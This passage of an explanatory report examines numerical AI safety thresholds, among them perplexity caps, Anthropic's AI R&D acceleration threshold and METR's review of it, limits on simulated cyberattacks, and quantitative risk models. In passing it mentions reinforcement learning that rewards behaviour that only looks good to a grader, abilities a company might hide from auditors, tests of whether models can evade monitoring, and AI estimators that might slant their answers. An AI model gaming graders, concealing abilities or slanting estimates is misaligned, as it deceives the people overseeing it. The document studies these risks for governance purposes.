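| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Because it happens after pretraining, it can raise a model's score by 22 points without changing the loss. A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. In Kaplan's words, loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This is a problem for a safety limit because ruling out dangerous abilities requires an upper bound.

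The history of OpenAI's graph illustrates the same point over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up during that time on three of the four capability measures it examined. Models that reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models and started from a higher level. Epoch AI links the change to several developments that arrived together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, neither of which perplexity measures.

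In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the other direction. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. But the capability indexes of Epoch AI and METR show no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that progress in this skill affects benchmark results independently of loss.

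Some of the divergence may come from the scales. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that equal steps on such scales need not be equal steps in ability. It compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly, and the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on modelling assumptions. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that models are getting cleverer seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

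The faster pace matters to developers even if nobody can say what it means for ability. A company whose loss was 0.05 above the limit would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate, but would take about four months at the new one. To predict when they will reach a limit, developers need to know the rate as well as the distance, and the rate changed with little notice.

### What a cap would do to progress

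Kaplan's second objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining would have a stronger reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include behaviour that only looks good to the grader. If Kaplan is right, the cap would hold down the metric but move the danger to a stage of training that the metric doesn't cover. This is partly a causal Goodhart effect, because pretraining is only one cause of capability and developers can still work on the others.

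In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, calculated the perplexity of each model's pretrained base, and fitted a linear formula that predicts Epoch score from that perplexity and the model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the predicted score rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall.

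If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks this might be the right amount of slowdown, but says it is far from certain that the result carries over. Under a real cap, companies would move staff and computing power into post-training, which would tend to make progress faster than he estimates.

Kaplan's figures are another reason to treat 52% as a low estimate. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, so the gain of 22 points at equal loss came more than three times as fast as Ivanov's 6.9 points a year. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different versions of the index. But Ivanov looked only at models that already reasoned, while the OpenAI comparison includes the jump in scores when reasoning models first appeared. A perplexity cap wouldn't have prevented that jump or prevent another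 like it.

Ivanov answered one objection to OpenAI's data, that measuring loss on code exaggerates recent progress because companies now train their models more heavily on code. He got much the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, on web pages or on a mixture of other texts.

Larsen and colleagues expect post-training to matter even more. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They also worry about an overhang, in which companies keep discovering better pretraining algorithms that they can't use while the cap holds. If a company later broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, companies could apply all these algorithms at once and return to near the original trend. Thieves could also steal the algorithms in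 the meantime. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised the same problem.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They respond to the overhang objection by arguing that a delay does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limits gradually or never. They argue that post-training makes the cap incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add other limits later. That reply depends on whether companies would add them. Kaplan worries that in the meantime the cap would change how companies train their models, and Larsen and colleagues don't address whether more reinforcement learning would make those models less safe.

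Kaplan would replace the single cap with several measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. It would also bring back the problem that developers can train towards or away from a benchmark's contents.

### Is a metric easier to game than an argument?

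Larsen and colleagues accept that companies could game a limit on perplexity, but they think such a limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough).

In the crudest trick, a company could build a model that never produces the letter Z. If a model gives a token zero probability and the token then appears, its loss is infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The model would therefore have infinite perplexity and count as the weakest ever made, but it could do almost anything that other models can. Any auditor would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions, such as training on data that makes a model predict badly in a way that is hard to undo. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to try retraining a model to bring out abilities that the company has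 hidden.

What counts as gaming may also be unclear. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because this works better. The model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction could then rise even though nobody meant to evade the cap. An auditor would have to decide whether the old measure still applies, and informed people could disagree.

Larsen and colleagues are right to prefer a metric to a safety case as long as the auditors have full access. A company can fake its perplexity only by changing the model, the data or the test, and an auditor can find the change. A company that submits a weak safety case may have changed nothing and broken no specific rule, so its critics can say only that they aren't convinced. Without access, the metric mostly loses this advantage. Readers of a safety case can at least look for gaps in the reasoning,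 but someone who receives only a loss of 0.80, measured on private code, has nothing to examine. Pachocki's essay doesn't name an adjudicator, and Larsen and colleagues give their support only on the condition that a reasonable third party fills that role. Kaplan's reply suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

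## Can a numerical limit settle a close case?

Even a crude measurement can classify a model that is far from a numerical limit, but the classification becomes unreliable when the measurement error is larger than the distance to the limit. Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 with its threshold for AI-driven research, which the company crosses if AI helps to double the pace of progress. In November, an outside evaluator used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2.

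### What has to double

A company that uses AI to build AI may stop understanding its own work. In the papers for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may lose visibility" into processes that people could then find hard to understand and control.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the wording that took effect in July, which gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said in November that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not seem close to this. The second way has four parts.

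1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling, meaning that one year brings the progress that would take two years at the baseline pace.
2. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
3. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
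4. Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Applying the limit of 2 still requires judgement. The phrase "observe or expect" means that two companies with identical test results could reach opposite verdicts if one forecasts faster progress. "Plausible" sets a low bar, since many people would use it for something with a one-in-three chance of being true. Nobody has put a figure on "substantial part".

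The choice of baseline can change the answer just as easily. Suppose a company's models now gain 19 points a year on a capability scale. That is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points but less than 1.5 times a baseline of 13. To apply the definition, Anthropic has to decide how long a period of fast progress must last to count as "extended", and when AI began to help enough to disqualify a period.

Setting a numerical limit also requires choosing a scale. Anterola and colleagues propose a limit for the whole industry, in three steps: measure AI progress, fix a baseline trend, and decide whether a new model breaks it. They say this would cover the language that all three main companies already use. But one of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions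 that developers haven't focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of older data for the test, so it could have missed a change.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's policy notes that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, and the gap between the two is large. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Even if Kwa is right, progress could be well short of doubling.

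Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling total progress from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, so algorithmic progress has to triple.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the faster pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is 10 times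 as much.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, but they are at least consistent with Cotra's estimate. They also show that staff can feel many times faster when the company is only just reaching its threshold.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its first attempt to show that it was below the threshold, relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated, which the doubling condition is meant to cover. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because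 of other evidence that had appeared since.

Anthropic clarified the meaning of doubling in April and again in July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among its policy changes. In it, Anthropic said leading indicators (early signs of where progress is heading) pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

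Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements.

The confidential version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the figures for one of the leading indicators.

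"Less than a factor of 2" is accurate for 1.97 but would also be accurate for 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

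METR could make this criticism because the limit was a number. If Anthropic had written that acceleration was "not yet significant", METR would have had no definite limit to compare the private figures with.

### METR's own estimate

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to run those models themselves.

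The main measurement comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, though not every model has been tested on every benchmark. An analyst fits a line with one bend to the scores over time. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it, so a rise from 10 points a year to 19 gives 1.9.

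| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | "less than" 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| Index scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, October | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

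The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If that uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there would be roughly a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. To tell a true factor of 1.97 from one of 2, METR would have to make its error about twenty times smaller. That would take around 400 times as much data, because errors usually shrink with the square root of the number of measurements.

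Even with unlimited testing, evaluators would have to choose a method of estimation. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The figure of 1.4 again raises the question of which baseline to use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in that period, the later increase would look larger than it was, and a baseline taken from the company's fastest extended period of progress would give a smaller factor.

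Outsiders could not have reproduced the calculation, because it also depends on models that only Anthropic has. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

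METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The policy requires only that AI cause a "substantial part" of the doubling, which 80% surely is. If AI had to cause the whole doubling, Anthropic would still be below the threshold.

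Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster research could speed up every developer. But the same reason applies to any company near this threshold, so the evidence will tend to be secret whenever the verdict is close.

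### Crossing the line on a forecast

Anthropic changed its public position twice in about two weeks, in successive versions of the document that companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares. In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, Anthropic admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Zinner.

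On November 9, the system card for Mythos 5.2 stated that Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It explained that it had relied on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was progressing in general, not on its observations of current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

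These statements can all be true, because a doubling describes a series of models and Anthropic had judged a single model separately from the trend across the series. A reader looking for a yes or no in the number would still have been confused.

Cotra had reached a firmer conclusion on November 6, that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. The conclusion drew on METR's public findings that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it had stayed that high. Anthropic relied on its forecasts, while METR's verdict of "plausible" applied to the July models. Mowshowitz was unsurprised and thought the speed-up had been obvious for some time.

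The numerical limit didn't settle the case, but it did narrow the disagreement. Nearly everyone was arguing about a factor between 1 and 3, and critics could ask Anthropic for specific evidence. It is less clear that the limit caused the decision. Because the policy used the vague word "expect", Anthropic was able to declare the threshold met without first proving that the factor had reached 2. Had the policy used only "observe", the company could have waited for more test results while its research kept accelerating. Benchmarks are a lagging indicator here, since the research behind faster progress is already over by the time they show it.

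A verdict that gives this earlier warning is also harder to check. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions kept METR from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could use the same word to reach the opposite verdict by forecasting a slowdown.

### What the crossing obliged Anthropic to do

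Crossing the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Its policy sets out plans for this stage, including a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks on whether its models behave as intended. It wants its own testers to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. Its risk reports are supposed to describe progress on these plans and undergo outside review.

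The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, but they don't bind Anthropic. The company's promise to delay development applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. According to the November 10 filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

A company improving its models 1.97 times as fast is not meaningfully safer than one improving them twice as fast, so a sudden change in obligations at exactly 2 would be arbitrary. A developer could make the change less abrupt by phasing in safeguards, for instance by starting some monitoring at 1.5 and having all of it in place by 2. Measurement error would still affect when each step began, but a small error could no longer determine whether all of the safeguards applied or none did.

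### Counting completed attacks

A limit on what a model does in a fixed test might avoid these problems, because nobody would have to choose a historical baseline or forecast anything. Anterola and colleagues measure skill in cyberattacks with a simulated network attack that has 32 steps, and a regulator could set the limit at completing all 32 without human help, even once. Such a limit would also fill a gap, because Anthropic dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026, having earlier written that the exact threshold was "not clear at present".

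One success proves that the model can complete the attack, unless the test is faulty, but a failure proves much less. Suppose an evaluator runs the model ten times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10. That is 35% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time, and still 2.8% for one that succeeds 30% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate goes from 0 to about 31%, so ten failures are compatible with a model that completes the attack 30% of the time.

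| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 runs | In 30 runs | In 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 2.8% | under 0.01% | effectively zero |

To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 runs without a success, and to be as confident that it is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299. If a single success breaches the limit, the number of runs also determines how strict the limit is. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of breaching it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. A developer that runs fewer tests is therefore more likely to stay within the limit, even if it isn't trying to game it.

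### Does a confidence bound help?

A drafter can't prevent one lucky run from condemning a model by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate to be above zero. If the interval is calculated with the exact method, a model crosses that line if and only if it succeeds at least once. One success in ten runs gives an interval from about 0.3% to 44.5%, while zero successes gives a lower end of exactly zero. A single success is enough because a model with a true success rate of zero would never succeed.

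The same rule becomes much weaker with the cruder approximation found in many introductory textbooks. The interval for one or two successes in ten extends below zero, so a model needs three successes to cross the limit. A model with a true success rate of 30% would stay under the limit 38% of the time. Two evaluators could both apply a "95% confidence" rule to the same ten runs and disagree about whether a model that had completed the attack twice was over the limit.

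Requiring an upper bound on the success rate would help somewhat. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10%, ten runs would never be enough, even if none succeeded, so choosing a small sample would put the developer at a disadvantage. But the regulator would then have to justify the 10% figure, which would again require an argument about expected harm.

### The budget for each run

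The result also depends on how much computing power the model may use. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of required steps, so the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step. A model with a 93% chance at each of the 32 steps would complete the attack about 10% of the time (0.93^32). If it had enough computing power to retry each failed step once, with the same 93% chance, its chance at each step would rise to 99.5%, and it would complete the attack about 85% of the time.

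Real models will gain less than this, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a step will often fail again in the same way. Still, a model that fails a test on a small budget might succeed for an attacker with a larger one. So "any full completion" is a precise limit only if it also specifies the budget.

The chain also affects how much warning the limit gives. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time gets through about nine steps on average before its first failure and completes the attack 3% of the time, so ten runs will probably show no completions. At 96% per step, it averages 17 or 18 steps and finishes 27% of the time, and at 98% it averages 23 steps and finishes more than half the time. A developer that tracks only completions might see none for several generations of models and then a great many at once, even though the average number of steps had been rising throughout.

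To make results comparable, evaluators start every model from the same fixed entry point, so the test does not measure whether a model can find a way in. Completing the test is therefore not equivalent to a successful crime. Anterola and colleagues call the test the best available public proxy for how often real attacks would succeed, but not a direct estimate.

Whoever sets the budget must also choose whether to measure it in tokens or money. If the limit is set in tokens, the verdict on a model stays the same even as the attack gets cheaper for criminals. If it is set in dollars, the model can do more within the budget each year as prices fall, so a model that was below the threshold at release could cross it later without anyone changing the model.

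## Can unacceptable risk be stated as a probability of harm?

A simulated cyberattack shows what a model can do, but not how many criminals will use the model against real companies or how much they will steal. A risk threshold accounts for both because it limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a government could forbid any release that adds more than $150 million a year to expected losses from one type of cybercrime, or more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

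These two examples limit different things. Expected harm is an average over everything that might happen, so 20 extra thefts of $5 million each count the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, since both come to $100 million. A government that mainly fears disasters would have to limit them separately. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators of other industries more often set limits as several pairs of likelihood and severity than as a single expected value, at least for deaths.

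Risk thresholds can also be vague. Koessler and colleagues give the example "only proceed if risk is deemed low", and count Google's 2018 promise to go ahead only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" as a very vague one.

### The case for limiting harm directly

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern what society cares about, while a capability threshold may be set on a skill that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

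The main drawback is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about potential attackers. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and a calculation can make a convenient estimate look more plausible. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that nobody estimates the overall risk directly.

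They recommend that companies:

1. define risk thresholds as a basis for their decisions
2. use them to help set capability thresholds
3. rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

Risk estimates can also be used directly in making a decision, but for now Koessler and colleagues want them to inform the decision, not determine it. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically. Decisions can rely more on the estimates if they improve.

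### How to estimate expected harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to produce such an estimate in six steps.

1. Choose scenarios that represent a large part of the danger. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that uses ransomware against small firms.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack, and the damage per successful attack.
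3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose measurable signs of how much AI helps, such as scores on a hacking test.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model reached a given score. They give a most likely value and a range.
6. Combine the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and calculates the harm. The results show how likely different levels of damage are.

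The table works through an invented case with only one uncertain quantity, the success rate with AI.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $5 million | $50 million | |
| With AI, low estimate | 1,500 | 1% | $5 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| With AI, central estimate | 1,500 | 2% | $5 million | $150 million | $100 million |
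| With AI, high estimate | 1,500 | 4% | $5 million | $300 million | $250 million |

The success rate varies by a factor of four, but the harm added by AI varies by a factor of ten, because the $50 million baseline is subtracted from every total. Estimates of this added harm are therefore less certain than estimates of total harm.

Suppose the limit is $150 million of added harm. If experts give the central estimate a 50% chance of being right and the other two 25% each, the average addition is about $119 million, within the limit. But there is a 25% chance that the model adds $250 million. The drafter has to specify whether the limit applies to the average or to the high estimate, and the choice depends on how much the drafter minds blocking a safe model compared with releasing a dangerous one.

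To turn this limit into a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, a developer can calculate the success rate at which harm would reach the limit. With 1,500 attempts and $5 million in harm from each success, that rate is about 2.7%. The developer would then set the capability threshold at the test score that experts associate with that rate.

The drafter also has to decide which risks to add together before applying the limit. If the limit is $150 million of expected harm per scenario, a developer with ten scenarios could add almost $1.5 billion in total and still comply. Similarly, Kasirzadeh (2024) warns in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that each model in a family could stay below a given level of catastrophic risk while the family as a whole exceeds it.

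### What the experts' estimates rest on

Linking a test score to real harm depends on expert judgement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They looked at one step of an attack on a large company, in which criminals who have already got in by email try to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

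In a two-hour online workshop, security experts studied five of the exercises, which the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each exercise, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that exercise was the hardest their AI model could solve. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that had mastered Cybench. If nothing else about the attack changed, the higher range would multiply expected harm by 1.6 to 2.6.

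These figures come from only a few experts. Of the 20 invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Their opinions diverged widely, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. Even a question that asks for a number can be interpreted in different ways. Anterola and colleagues also report scores of about 93% on Cybench, so the test can no longer measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

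*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the six steps to nine cyber scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants make estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. According to Anterola and colleagues, the Delphi study covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Barrett and colleagues also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked all the models' estimates for implausible values.

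At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 specialists, some participants were concerned about using language models to estimate the danger of AI models, but many wanted to find out whether it works. People who know both AI and a field such as malware are scarce and expensive. However, the method is circular, and a more capable model might slant its answers. Human experts also disagree so much that it is hard to check the models' estimates against theirs.

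### An estimate for cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues made a simpler calculation for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026. They divided their baseline of $500 billion a year among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assumed how many extra attempts the model would cause and how many of those would succeed. For phishing, they started from 80 million attempts a year and a loss of $10,000 per success. They assumed that AI would add 20% more attempts, of which 12% would succeed:

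16 million extra attempts × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Across all ten kinds of attack, public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year. The figure ranges from $13.6 billion with a baseline of $100 billion to $135.8 billion with a baseline of $1 trillion.

The $500 billion comes from an outside estimate. The success rate for attacks on large companies comes from the simulated network attack, which the model completed in six of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues say they chose most of the other inputs themselves, including how to divide the baseline, how many attempts AI would add, and how far restricting access would reduce harm. They present the figures as an illustration of the method, not a forecast.

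Anterola and colleagues' one direct measurement of the model has a limited effect on their total. The calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack, because about 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing. They also estimated the success rate for attacks on large companies in a second way, by multiplying the chances of success at each step, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They call the sevenfold gap an open question. Using the lower rate would reduce the total only to about $52 billion.

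The choice of what to count matters more. Anterola and colleagues count only the attempts that AI adds. This leaves out criminals who were already active and now succeed more often, so in the invented case it would give $50 million instead of $100 million. If existing attackers matched the new ones' success rates wherever those rates are higher than before, the $67.9 billion would rise to about $164 billion. But the calculation also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If AI defences prevented half of the added harm from the more common attacks, the $67.9 billion would fall to $43.1 billion.

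Anterola and colleagues compare the results with a reference level of $1 billion a year. They take the figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than to a year's losses.

| Who can use the model | Added harm a year | Range, depending on the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
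| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

A tenfold uncertainty about the baseline doesn't change the verdict in any row, because none of the ranges includes $1 billion. But the verdict on vetted customers depends on how well vetting works, which Anterola and colleagues had to assume. If vetting were ten times less effective than they assumed, the central estimate would be $3.2 billion. They therefore treat the assumed figure as a target for auditors to check. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access.

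With public access, the result is $49.9 billion even for a model that can't complete the simulated attack. This is far over the $1 billion reference level, though the assumptions about common crimes may be too high for such a model. Either the public has long had access to models with an unacceptable level of risk, or the reference level is too strict, or the estimates are too high, but the calculation can't show which.

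Anterola and colleagues propose completion of the simulated attack as the limit, and they write that this limit would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. The risk estimate gives a reason to worry about the capability but doesn't determine where the threshold goes, so it has a smaller role here than Koessler and colleagues intended.

### Why biology has no number yet

The same formula applies to biological weapons, but Anterola and colleagues could not supply values for it. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths per attack is hypothetical. Researchers can use records of real attacks to correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but they have no such records for biology.

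Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. As with a cyberattack, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, which limits how much AI can raise it by helping with only one stage. If attackers already get through planning half the time, help with planning alone can at most double their overall chance.

Some stages are easier to pass because they offer alternative routes. If there are three independent routes and each works 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 27%, so an estimate that included only one route would be much too low. Anterola and colleagues say that estimates of how far the routes can substitute for one another still rest on contested expert judgement.

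They also looked for a test that could serve the same purpose as the simulated network attack does for cybercrime. They found none that was hard enough for current models, confirmed by independent groups and broad enough to cover a whole attack, so they only describe a possible future limit. It would apply if, for example, AI more than doubled the chance of a successful attack at the upper end of the estimates (the 90th percentile), mainly by helping with the practical stages. Experts have not yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates this would require.

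Such a limit would also be relative. Koessler and colleagues advise against relative limits because the same percentage increase means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

### Updating the estimate with new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as a model's autonomy and the number of attacks a criminal can run at once, with a probability for each state of each variable. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

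Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model can run a phishing campaign by itself. They put the chance of intolerable harm at 50% if it can and 5% if it can't, which makes 14% overall. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability pass, along with 30% of models without it. The chance that the model has the ability rises to 43%, and the chance of intolerable harm rises to 24%. The developer can see the risk moving towards a limit before anyone is sure what the model can do.

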